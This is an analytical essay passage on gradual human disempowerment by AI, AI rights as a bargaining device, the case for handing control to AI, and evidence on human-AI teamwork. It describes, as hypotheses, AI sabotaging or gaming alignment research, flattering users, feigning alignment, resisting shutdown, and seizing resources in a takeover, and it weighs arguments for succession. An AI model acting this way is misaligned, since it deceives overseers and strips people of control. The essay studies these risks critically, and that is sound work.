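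Davidson concludes that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few people. He accepts that all humans could lose power even if developers solved technical alignment, but guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He does not derive this estimate from a model or give separate probabilities for these outcomes.

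Davidson and Greenblatt both defend the claim that some people will stay in charge, which is much weaker than the claim that people in general will. Davidson thinks power could become concentrated without a coup. The owners of capital and the people who control AI could let markets run while everyone else lost their wages and then their political influence. Greenblatt grants that the typical person should not find his argument reassuring.

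Davidson suggests spreading ownership more widely by having the state tax AI and give everyone some of the money. The law would require people to invest it and let them spend only the interest, so their income would not depend on a new decision to redistribute each year.

### Why half-aligned AI might not last

AI that doesn't seek power might still serve people badly, for instance by flattering them or playing down long-term risks. Davidson thinks the argument for gradual disempowerment is most distinctive in a world full of such AI, but he doubts that this intermediate level of alignment would be stable.

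Disempowerment would take years, and in that time developers could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times faster than a person. If these systems were aligned well enough to make some progress, they would help build better-aligned successors, which would make more progress. If they made little progress and nobody realized it, one explanation would be that they were sabotaging the research, in which case the danger would be the more familiar one of AI that seeks power.

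Davidson notices a gap in this argument. AI systems might not sabotage alignment research but still produce whatever earned a good rating, whether or not it worked. He thinks people would probably notice, but allows that this behavior might persist. The gap seems serious because the cycle of improvement depends on telling good alignment research from bad. If developers' tests miss a fault in one generation of AI, they may also miss it in the research that generation produces.

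Companies might also know how to build truthful AI but decline to sell it, because customers prefer flattery or because honest answers make the company look bad. Davidson made the strongest case he could for this objection to his own view and found it more convincing than he had expected. He still thinks companies are unlikely to act this way, since their own staff would have good reason to want the truth.

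### Whom the AI serves

In a reply under Davidson's post, Kulveit argues that the dispute depends partly on what "aligned" means. He agrees that gradual disempowerment requires misaligned AI if "aligned" means carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. But he thinks it could also happen with AI that is aligned only in the sense that it does what its developer wants and approves of, and doesn't handle conflicts egregiously badly. He expects AI that works for institutions to serve the institutions' interests, which may differ from those of the people nominally in charge.

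Kulveit's example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, which descends from bodies that collected customs for the king from around the 13th century. The king then had a large say in the taxes and could spend the revenue. The authority still collects taxes in the king's name, but he no longer controls the taxes or how the money is spent. Kulveit thinks presidents and ministers could end up in the same position if government AI served the state as a whole. If it served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship.

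Another commenter replied that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave up power with those examples in mind. This is a good objection to the idea that people lose power gradually, before they notice, but it doesn't affect Kulveit's point that a ruler can keep the title long after losing control of the money.

Greenblatt replies that people would ask their AI for advice before letting this happen. Kulveit imagines an adviser that confirms the danger, says avoiding it would require massive government reform, and refuses to help because the law forbids it from destabilizing the state. Advice also helps only if people act on it. If half the governments in an arms race let their advisers negotiate a treaty but the other half ignore theirs, the race continues.

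Duvenaud doubts that loyal advocates would be enough, even if everyone listened to them. He compares people to monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a city. Some monkeys have human representatives who sincerely argue for them. But other humans pursue their own growth, and the representatives, who cannot always take part in creating wealth, become a small and weak constituency. Companies and the government keep bidding for the forest or taxing it until even the monkeys with index funds have to sell and then go broke paying rent.

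The story assumes part of what it is meant to support, because most of the humans in the city never worked for any monkey. Davidson and Greenblatt can reply that if people own all the AI, no such independent population exists. Duvenaud then needs something else to fill that role, and Kulveit's institutions are the obvious candidate. Duvenaud himself is unsure whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

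David Krueger, another of the paper's co-authors, describes two rival groups. Group A asks its AI for as much power as possible by the end of the week. Group B asks for the same, but only if its humans are sure to stay in charge. If only the stronger group survives, Krueger expects it to be A, with its humans no longer in power. Greenblatt asks why the weaker group would disappear, and suspects that they really disagree about whether staying in charge sets a group back once or continually.

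Suppose, using invented figures, that the two groups start with equal resources. If staying in charge takes a tenth of B's resources once, and both groups then grow at the same rate, B keeps 47 per cent of the total for good. If it instead makes B fall 1 per cent further behind A every week, B has about 7 per cent after five years. Checking an AI thoroughly before using it could be a one-off loss, whereas waiting for human approval is a continuing one. Greenblatt's position is therefore strongest where people own the results but no longer approve the decisions.

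Krueger adds that some leaders may knowingly give up control. A ruler might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI take over afterwards, and pressure others into similar bargains. A truthful adviser can't prevent this by warning the ruler, who already knows that the AI will take over.

### A pension fund run by AI

Imagine a pension fund with 100,000 members and $20 billion. An AI picks the investments, votes at shareholder meetings and pays the pensions. The members don't work, and nobody at the fund could do the AI's job.

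If Davidson is right, the members can be comfortable with this. They receive an income, and each can ask a personal AI adviser whether the fund is serving them. If it isn't, they can elect trustees to replace its AI.

Their share of the economy is harder to keep. Suppose the fund earns 20 per cent a year and pays out 5 per cent of its assets, while other owners earn the same but reinvest everything. After 16 years the fund has grown more than ninefold, but its size relative to the other owners' holdings has halved. Under Davidson's rule that people may spend all their interest, the fund would stay at $20 billion while the others' holdings grew sixfold in ten years. The members could live well and still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment.

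The fund's AI may also serve the fund better than it serves the members. Suppose a power company proposes to sell a town's electricity to data centres, which pay more. The fund's AI, instructed to maximize returns, votes in favour. Members who live in the town get slightly higher pensions but lose their electricity. They can try to change the fund's vote, but the sale will still go ahead if other funds support it, so they need an agreement between funds or a law. Their advisers can tell them this but cannot arrange either.

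Their powers as owners also depend on rules that a government can change. In *Trump is driving capital out of capitalism*, Behar (2026) accuses the US administration of stripping away shareholders' rights to vote for directors, obtain information and raise concerns with management. This is an opinion piece by a shareholder advocate, but a government could indeed weaken owners' control without cutting their dividends.

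A government could take the dividends too. Kulveit notes that people in Britain and the United States tend to see property rights as very stable, although they depend on the state to enforce them. Davidson asks why this dependence would matter more than it does now, and Duvenaud answers that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. If people's only income came from the state, he told 80,000 Hours, many would feel forced to become something like full-time activists, campaigning for larger payments to their group. Davidson's plan would reduce the need for that, since people would own their investments, but a later government could still repeal the plan.

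On balance, the members are more likely to keep their income than their control. They could lose either even if the AI never disobeys anyone. But in most of these cases other people gain what the members lose, which fits Davidson's prediction of concentrated power better than a prediction that all humans will lose power.

### Contracts with misaligned AI

Davidson's case relies on AI that serves its owners. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider capable AI that has goals of its own. They propose giving it the legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who damage it, as corporations can.

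At present AI systems are property. A company has good reason to shut down or retrain one whose goals differ from its own, and a system that can plan has good reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which humans and AI can each attack, meaning try to disempower the other permanently, or hold back. They chose the payoffs for illustration:

| What the two sides do | Payoffs without trade | Payoffs with lasting trade |
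|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Only one attacks | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 each | More than 5,000 each |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking yields 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if it does not. Both therefore attack and end up worse off than if neither had, which is a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty not to attack would not help, because no court would be left to enforce it against a side that broke it and won.

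But courts can enforce small bargains, such as trading computing time for a vaccine. In the model, each bargain is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 of them, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than it could win by attacking. Each side then does best by keeping the peace, provided it expects the other to do the same. If it expects an attack, it still does best by attacking, so each side also needs evidence that the other intends to trade. Salib and Goldstein think that granting AIs the rights would itself provide some of that evidence.

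This result depends on trade lasting. Salib and Goldstein do not discount future gains, and write that discounting them would generally just mean more trades were needed. That is true only if the discount is small. Suppose each trade has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the last. The two sides can expect about 1,000 trades, worth 3,000 to each, and a surprise attack is worth more. With these payoffs, trade is worth more than attack only if the chance is below 6 in 10,000. Larger gains from each trade would raise that limit, but if an AI expected to become self-sufficient soon, the chance could easily exceed it.

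Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and Israelis became more likely to vote for peace after researchers gave them the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks. These findings are encouraging, but they involve groups that could go on gaining from each other, so they provide little evidence about what happens once one side has nothing to offer.

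### When the AI no longer needs the trade

Salib and Goldstein concede that their scheme fails once people have nothing to offer, because the AI then does best by seizing their resources. They argue that it could take a long time to reach that point, because an AI might hire people even for work it does better itself. They compare the AI to a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. She does better to pay an accountant $300, because half an hour of her time is worth $500.

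Whether an AI is in the lawyer's position depends on what it is short of. If it is short of chips, it may pay people to look after its servers, since people don't need AI chips to live. If it is short of energy, people are using up what it needs, so it has an incentive to take over the power supply and, as Salib and Goldstein put it, "let humans starve in the dark".

Fear of a destructive war could keep the peace for a while, even without trade. In one example, war destroys 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can then expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives them more than that. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 90 per cent, it can expect 72 per cent from war and people can expect 8 per cent. Peace may still hold, but it would leave people with only between 8 and 28 per cent.

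Salib and Goldstein would not give AI the right to copy itself, improve itself or keep its activities private, and would let it keep its other rights only if it did not use its wealth to become more dangerous. These limits might slow the change in the odds, but people would have to enforce them against an increasingly rich opponent.

The proposal also conflicts with Davidson's argument about income, which works best if AI systems own nothing. Giving aligned AI property rights would create rival owners without making people safer, but a misaligned AI denied those rights could lose its main reason to keep the peace. A government would therefore need to know whether an AI was aligned, and a misaligned AI might have good reason to appear aligned.

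## The view that handing over to AI is no loss

Ownership and contracts would let people keep some power while AI did the work. Some writers think people should give up much of that power, or would lose little by doing so. They make two separate claims. The first is that people would be better off with a handover, a deliberate transfer of decisions from people to AI, if the AI were aligned. The second is that succession, the replacement of humanity by AI, would be acceptable or even good.

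The first kind of handover is disempowerment that people choose for their own benefit, whereas succession can include extinction. Someone who wants AI to run the health service because it would save more lives has no reason to welcome human extinction.

### Letting an abler decision-maker decide

Davidson thinks Kulveit and colleagues assume throughout their paper that handing decisions to AI is bad. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he calls people "selfish, close-minded, incompetent" and expects that aligned AI could be much better in all these respects. He concludes that refusing to hand over control to it could be "a grave mistake".

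Davidson thinks it matters whether a decision is good for people, or is what they would have wanted, but not whether a person made it. An aligned AI that knows more than people do would meet this standard more often. He even thinks a handover could increase people's effective control, just as a patient who wants to recover is more likely to do so if the surgeon chooses where to cut.

He also compares human rule to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. But a ten-year-old grows up and takes over from the parents, and a court can remove parents who abuse their position. The comparison therefore supports a temporary guardianship under outside supervision better than a permanent one.

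Davidson's argument applies only once people have strong evidence that an AI is deeply aligned, which he says means more than not trying to kill everyone. The blogger Scott Alexander sets a similar condition for a more sweeping handover. If people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, he would tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes this proposal and doubts that anyone could ever establish that such an AI was fully aligned.

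### Taking control back

Current methods do not establish that an AI is aligned. Nisan Stiennon (2026), a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, writes that the algorithms for aligning AI do not work perfectly and that developers probably won't fix them in time. Tests may also miss a misaligned AI that pretends to be aligned.

How sure people need to be that an AI is aligned before handing over to it depends on whether they could reverse the handover. Suppose that over the next 100 years human decisions would produce 60 units of good a year, an aligned AI's decisions 90, and a misaligned AI's none. A permanent handover is worth making only if the AI has at least a two-in-three chance of being aligned. If people could notice a failure and take control back after one year, a 2 per cent chance would be enough, because they would be risking 60 units once to gain 30 a year for a century.

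Waiting can also be better than handing over now or refusing for ever. In the same example, a permanent handover to an AI with an 80 per cent chance of being aligned yields 7,200 units on average, compared with 6,000 if people stay in charge. But if ten more years of research raised that chance to 95 per cent, waiting would yield about 8,300. Davidson could therefore be right about what would be lost by refusing for ever, even if handing over now would be a mistake.

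Kulveit and colleagues warn that the loss of human influence could be effectively irreversible, which would put the handover closer to the two-in-three case. People would lose the skills they needed to govern, and a misaligned AI might resist giving power back. A society could start with a handover that covers one city or expires after five years. Such a trial would reveal ordinary incompetence, but not how the AI would behave once nobody could stop it.

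### The worth of governing oneself

Some people would object to a handover even if they knew the AI was aligned. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux worries that people who leave decisions to machines may lose their agency, and with it part of what makes them human. Similarly, a country ruled competently and kindly by foreigners may still want independence, even if its own politicians would run the hospitals worse.

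One reply is that most people govern very little now. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who favours succession, points out that most of humanity has no influence over who controls atom bombs or nation states. But limited self-government can still be worth having. Voters who almost never decide an election individually can remove a government together, which they could not do after a permanent handover.

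Evidence about AI's competence cannot settle how much quality people should give up in their decisions in order to make them themselves. But if people value governing themselves, an AI that did what they wanted would leave some decisions to them, including some it could make better. An AI that made every decision because it was the best decision-maker would then be misaligned in at least that respect.

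### Moravec's mind children

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made an early and influential case for succession. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) argues that technological progress and economic competition will inevitably lead to machines far more intelligent than people. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) draws a "loose parallel" between the development of machines and the evolution of animals, comparing industrial machinery without computers to single-celled organisms and the best robots of the time to the simpler invertebrates. He expected a thousandfold increase in computing power within a decade to make reptile-like machines possible.

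Moravec does not regard handing over to intelligent machines as a defeat for humanity. In *Robot* (1999), he writes that these machines will grow out of human work and will "learn our skills, and share our goals and values", so people can see them as "children of our minds". He thinks people will want the machines to surpass them, as parents want their children to. He also expects many of our descendants to transfer their minds into machines in the hope of immortality, so the end of the human body need not be the end of the person. Platt reports in *Superhumanism* (1995) that Moravec considers the displacement of humans as the dominant form of life both inevitable and desirable.

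The comparison with children depends heavily on the machines sharing human values. Parents may be proud of a daughter who becomes richer than they are, but less so if she does it by taking their house. Moravec expects machines to share our values, whereas alignment researchers are still trying to ensure it. A child's success also doesn't usually require the parents to disappear.

### Sutton's case for succession

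Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error from rewards. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a four-step argument that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organization gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
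3. They will go on to build intelligence beyond the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI or to people augmented by AI. Patel accepted all four steps of the argument, but the last, that the most intelligent end up with the most power and wealth, is open to doubt. The cleverest people do not generally rule countries or own most of the wealth, and on Davidson's account of ownership, an owner could keep whatever a more intelligent AI earned. The disagreement among states described in the first step may also be less of an obstacle than it seems, since rival states could agree to limit AI while disagreeing about almost everything else.

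Succession might be inevitable and still be bad, so Sutton gives separate reasons to welcome it. He thinks understanding intelligence would be a great success for science and the humanities. He also sees AI as the start of a new stage in the universe, after the formation of stars, planets and life. People can have children without understanding how minds work, but designers who understood intelligence could change it as they wished. In the summary of a talk, *The future of AI*, he urges people to embrace this step with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

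Today's leading AI systems are a poor example of this kind of design, because developers train them on vast amounts of data and often cannot explain why they behave as they do. Patel likewise worried about giving so much power so quickly to entities that people don't fully understand.

Sutton suggested that people can choose to see AI systems as their offspring. Patel replied that kinship is not enough, because we would worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis even though they would be human. Sutton said he was open to change because he thought the present situation "pretty bad". Patel answered that even a Russian who disliked the tsar would have been wise to ask what kind of change the revolutionaries wanted. He would want AI to have values such as honesty and a refusal to do harm, which parents can teach their children without planning their lives.

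Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to teach, and has argued that AI need not always share human goals. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 discussion in which Sutton suggested treating some AI systems more like citizens, who can live together peacefully despite having different aims. He thought that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. Unlike Moravec's argument, Sutton's therefore does not depend on the machines accepting our values.

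### What successors might lack

It may be possible to be highly intelligent without being conscious. AI successors could settle other planets and prove difficult theorems without experiencing any of it. If only conscious lives have value, replacing humanity with such systems would destroy everything of value on Earth except the surviving animals. Talking to the systems would not show whether they are conscious, since a model trained on human writing can describe pain whether or not it feels any. Sutton's concern about slavery also applies only if people can wrong AI systems.

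Conscious successors might still spend their time on things people consider worthless. Davidson imagines a society that tolerates AI systems using its resources to make paperclips. People there come to favour succession partly because it justifies what they are already doing, even though by their own standards the AI is pursuing "nothing of value".

A defender of succession who answers that human standards are too narrow needs some other standard by which the successors are better than us. Sutton's doubts about universal values make it hard to supply one.

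Another objection is that the people whom AI would replace have not agreed to it. Sutton himself says that change should be voluntary rather than imposed, and succession could hardly meet that condition while billions of people opposed it. Lovely (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that "no one voted for this", referring to the attempt to build machines that replace people. Moravec's descendants could each agree to move into a machine, but not on a neighbour's behalf. Torres (2026) writes in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that many of those who want posthumans to take over reject succession by separate AI systems, because they want the posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves.

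The objection is weaker if the change is slow, nobody dies early and people freely choose to have fewer children. It then applies mainly to any loss of power those people did not choose.

### The dispute of November 2026

Arguments about handover became a public dispute between AI companies on 25 November 2026. Citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, Mills (2026) wrote in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had come to believe that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent AI. Mills also mentioned an old company slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

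Mills presented recent remarks by rival executives as criticism of this view, though the executives had not named Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future", and elsewhere called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, Newsweek reported (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Amodei wrote that people should not trade away "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that faster decisions would not justify giving up self-government.

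Amodei accused the Axios article of blurring the difference between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task from beginning to end. He opposes AI governing society, but thinks it is often desirable for AI to complete whole tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He would still slow or stop automation in some cases, such as when it severely disrupts jobs or when AI builds its successors without adequate human supervision.

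He also said that rival executives repeated slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", as Mills reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). Constantin reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026) that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman sided with him. Axios stood by its report.

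The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his own earlier remarks. Most of the remarks Mills cites are compatible with Amodei's distinction. In February he said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but would also want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. A passage in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is harder to classify. It describes an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. That is closer to governing than to driving a car, although he presented it only as a possibility.

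The distinction is also hard to apply when many small tasks add up. An AI that decides one disability benefit claim is completing a task, but if it decides every claim and officials rewrite the rules to match its decisions, it has begun to govern. Amodei accepts a similar point in making an exception for AI that builds its successors, since each piece of that work is only programming but the whole could leave people unable to keep control.

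Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's disavowal of handoverism consistent with his other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, doubts the disavowal, partly because other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover, and says the public strongly opposes it.

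### When people end the alliance themselves

Competition can force people out of an alliance with AI, but they may also leave by choice, so an alliance that would survive competition could still end. A company that values human control accepts some delay and expense to keep it. If its leaders come to think they would lose nothing by handing over to AI, they have no reason to accept either, even if the company has no rival.

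Competition may spread this belief. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" and observes that organizations of all kinds tend to end up "giving more of oneself" to the machine future because doing so has brought success. If the companies that hand over the most to AI grow fastest, their leaders' views will spread along with their products. In the society Davidson imagines, people similarly change their beliefs to suit what they gain from AI.

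People who think a handover to AI is inevitable may help bring it about even if they don't approve of it. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) describes a lecture by Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He used "silent consensus" for the expectation that AI will come to run companies and governments, and said people share it because they think it inevitable, not because they think it good. Ball rejects this view, and points out that people who held it five or ten years ago would have expected AI as capable as today's to have caused far more unemployment. But a company that believes its rivals will hand over anyway has little reason to hold back.

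Mowshowitz is more pessimistic than Ball. He thinks that if people build superintelligent AI, the known alternatives to handover are either worse or too unstable to last. If he is right, people who build superintelligent AI while opposing handover may only be postponing the choice.

A few executives could also end the alliance by giving an AI control over the development of its successors, without asking anyone outside the company. If that handover proved irreversible, billions of people who had wanted to stay in charge would lose that choice.

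## Whether a person still improves the joint result

A company that cares only about results will still keep people involved in its decisions if they improve on what its AI would do alone. That requires synergy, which means that the human and the AI do better together than either would alone. Augmentation is a lower standard, because it requires only that they do better together than the human would alone. If an AI raises a doctor's accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, it has augmented the doctor. But if the AI alone would have reached 90 per cent, a hospital that wanted only accuracy would do better without the doctor.

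### When a weaker partner can help

Suppose an AI decides 1,000 cases and gets 950 right. A person reviews its answers and corrects 20 of the 50 errors. If the person changed nothing else, the team would get 970 right. But the person will also change some right answers to wrong ones, and the team beats the AI alone only if there are fewer than 20 of these. With 10, the team gets 960 right, and with 40 it gets 930.

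The person can be much less accurate than the AI and still help. Someone who would get only 850 cases right alone could raise the total to 970 if they are right on some of the 50 cases the AI gets wrong and know when to trust themselves. If they are wrong on all 50 of those cases too, they add nothing. If they always follow their own judgement, the total falls to 850.

As the AI improves, fewer wrong overrides by the person are enough to cancel the benefit of review. If the AI gets 990 of 1,000 cases right and the person still corrects two-fifths of its errors, the person saves 4 cases. Wrongly overriding 4 of the 990 correct answers, or 0.4 per cent, would cancel that gain, compared with 2.1 per cent for the weaker AI. These figures exclude the cost of review, which would lower the threshold further.

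People often fall short of this standard. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, on matters such as skin cancer and faked videos. When the AI disagreed with a person, the person adopted its answer only 34 per cent of the time if it was right, and rejected it 80 per cent of the time if it was wrong. On average, the AI correctly opposed the person in about 210 cases out of 1,000 and wrongly opposed them in about 130. People therefore got 104 cases right by rejecting bad advice but 139 wrong by rejecting good advice, so the team got 35 fewer cases right than the AI alone.

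Berger and colleagues recommend collecting the two judgements separately and asking a second person to settle any disagreement. This procedure beat giving people AI advice in all ten datasets, by about 4 percentage points overall. But on the same averages, the second person would choose correctly in about 149 of the 210 cases and 61 of the 130, a total of 210, which is the same number the AI alone would get right. The procedure beat the AI in some datasets, but on average it seems to recover the team's losses without adding much more.

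### Evidence the AI already has

A person who knows something useful may still make the team worse, because most of what they know is already in the AI's answer. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) model this in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* by treating each partner's evidence as a set of clues.

Suppose the person has 10 equally informative clues and the AI has 30, including 8 of the person's. Only 2 of the person's clues are new to the AI. The AI reports an overall verdict and how strongly its evidence supports it, so the person can't pick out the shared clues and has to decide how much weight to give each verdict. If *h* is the weight on the person's verdict and *a* the weight on the AI's, the team does as well as someone with this many independent clues:

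(10*h* + 30*a*)² / (10*h*² + 30*a*² + 16*ha*)

The 16 is twice the number of shared clues. It is there because a misleading shared clue affects both verdicts.

| How the person combines the verdicts | *h* | *a* | Worth in clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Gives the AI a quarter of full weight | 1 | 0.25 | 19.3 |
| Gives both full weight | 1 | 1 | 28.6 |
| Accepts the AI's verdict | 0 | 1 | 30 |
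| Uses the best possible weights | 0.25 | 0.93 | 30.5 |

Someone who gives both verdicts full weight counts the shared clues twice and does worse than the AI alone. Even the best weighting adds only the equivalent of half a clue. If the AI had all 10 of the person's clues, the best weight on the person's verdict would be zero.

Real users seem to be closest to the second row. Kong and colleagues used data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two language models. The help raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points, but they gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. GPT-4o, the stronger model, would have done better alone than people did with its help. GPT-4o is now old, and people who were as reluctant to rely on a better model would waste more of its ability.

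Trained professionals make similar mistakes. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists by the economist Alex Moehring and colleagues. Radiologists with an AI tool did about as well as those without it, although the tool alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of the radiologists. They gave the tool too little weight and counted evidence twice when both they and the tool had used it. Moehring suggests that a slightly weaker AI, trained on information the person doesn't have, can make a better team. A firm would still choose that team only if it also beat the strongest AI working alone.

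### How people lost their place in chess

Chess has the longest record of partnership between people and a stronger machine. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which both players could consult a computer during the game. He drew the first match 3–3 against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, a month after beating him 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess. Kasparov's advantage was much smaller when both players could use a computer to catch their tactical mistakes.

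Between 2005 and 2008, eight PAL/CSS "freestyle" chess tournaments let people use computers however they liked. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, compares 850 performances from these events with 849 by computers alone from the same years, using a later program, Stockfish 4, to judge the moves. The teams had 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's first choice, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'. About half of the computer performances came from matches with longer thinking times, which probably favoured the machines. Regan's figures suggest that the people in good teams still added something in 2008, though agreeing with Stockfish is not the same as winning games.

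In *What are humans still good for?*, a 2013 post on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen described what people contributed when they played chess with the help of programs. They steered the program's search, managed its clock and set traps in openings that the opposing program was known to play. They also noticed where two programs disagreed and had them search deeper. Cowen expected most of these contributions to fade as programs improved. Noticing disagreements might stay useful longer, but as all the programs approached perfection, it would become harder to tell which one to trust. Some players already thought that people added nothing in 90-minute games, though they still helped when they had a day for each move.

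Later, a program also took over choosing between chess programs. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* describes a system that combines up to ten chess AIs and switches between them when one gets stuck. The system was built from AlphaZero and plays better than AlphaZero alone.

Correspondence chess gives people the most time to contribute, since players have days for each move and may use any program. In the 32nd world championship, 119 of the 136 games were draws. *080. Stockfish vs. Stockfish* (2023), a blog post by a correspondence player, attributes 14 of the 17 decisive results to one player's withdrawal and a resignation in a level position. Two of the other three games were decided by one-move blunders, and only one was won by better play. The blogger thinks a skilled person might make a program very slightly stronger, but would have almost no chance of beating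 a weak player who follows Stockfish's advice.

The champion, Jon Edwards, disagreed about how much people add. He credited long-term planning, which he thought computers did badly, and described taking 38 moves to force an opponent to advance one pawn in a game that still ended in a draw. The results can't settle the matter, because every entrant was a person with access to a program. They show that differences between the human players hardly affected the score. If sound defence always draws, a small human contribution is also unlikely to show up in the results.

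Chess is close to the worst case for the human partner. The goal and rules are fixed, so nobody has to decide what winning means or notice that the situation has changed. Both partners see the whole board, whereas a doctor may see a patient limping when the AI has only the blood tests. A chess program can also practise against itself millions of times, but nobody can repeat a company merger to compare the results. Chess shows that a stronger machine can stop benefiting from human help, but not how soon this will happen in work where people choose the goal or have information the AI lacks.

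### What the experiments found

Laboratory experiments cover a wider range of tasks. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On average, AI improved people's performance, with human-AI teams scoring 0.64 higher than people alone. There was no synergy, however, because the teams scored on average 0.23 lower than the better of the human and the AI working alone.

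The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. Where people were better than the AI, teams beat both partners, with a *g* of 0.46. Where the AI was better, teams did worse than the AI alone, with a *g* of −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study, which used the same set-up and an equally accurate AI for both:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
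|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The bird result is clear evidence that a weaker partner can help a stronger one, but in that case the weaker partner was the AI. People had the final say in more than 95 per cent of the systems, and people who are good at a task are probably also better at telling when the AI is wrong. If this explains the pattern, a team can lose its synergy simply because the AI becomes better than the person, which leaves the final say with the partner who is worse at the task.

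Tasks in which people made something, such as a text or an image, had a *g* of 0.19, compared with −0.27 for tasks in which they chose between options. The positive figure comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance. But writing and design are plausibly easier to divide, with the person supplying an idea and the AI doing the routine parts.

These experiments may also underestimate people, because they gave participants little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. A typical experiment had 30 trials in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included such feedback. When people received both feedback and explanations of the AI's answers, *g* was 0.30, compared with −0.31 for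 explanations alone.

This is encouraging for workplaces where people use the same system for years. But the 0.30 comes from 24 results and is not clearly different from zero. No experiment randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. Many jobs also provide poor feedback. A radiologist may not learn about a missed cancer for two years, by which time the hospital may have a different AI.

### Newer models

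Most AI systems in the 2024 analysis were not generative and produced scores or classifications rather than text or images. In October 2026 the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, published an analysis of only generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. AI agents found and read the papers, and small checks by people and another AI found few serious mistakes. Across 420 papers, human-AI teams did better on average than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that allowed a comparison with the better partner, teams did worse on average than that partner alone (*g* = −0.35, or −0.20 without outliers).

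The new figure is too close to −0.23 to show that synergy has become rarer. But it comes from almost entirely different experiments, so older technology alone does not explain the lack of synergy. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so many of the models in it are much weaker than those of late 2026. Synergy was higher when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments might explain this.

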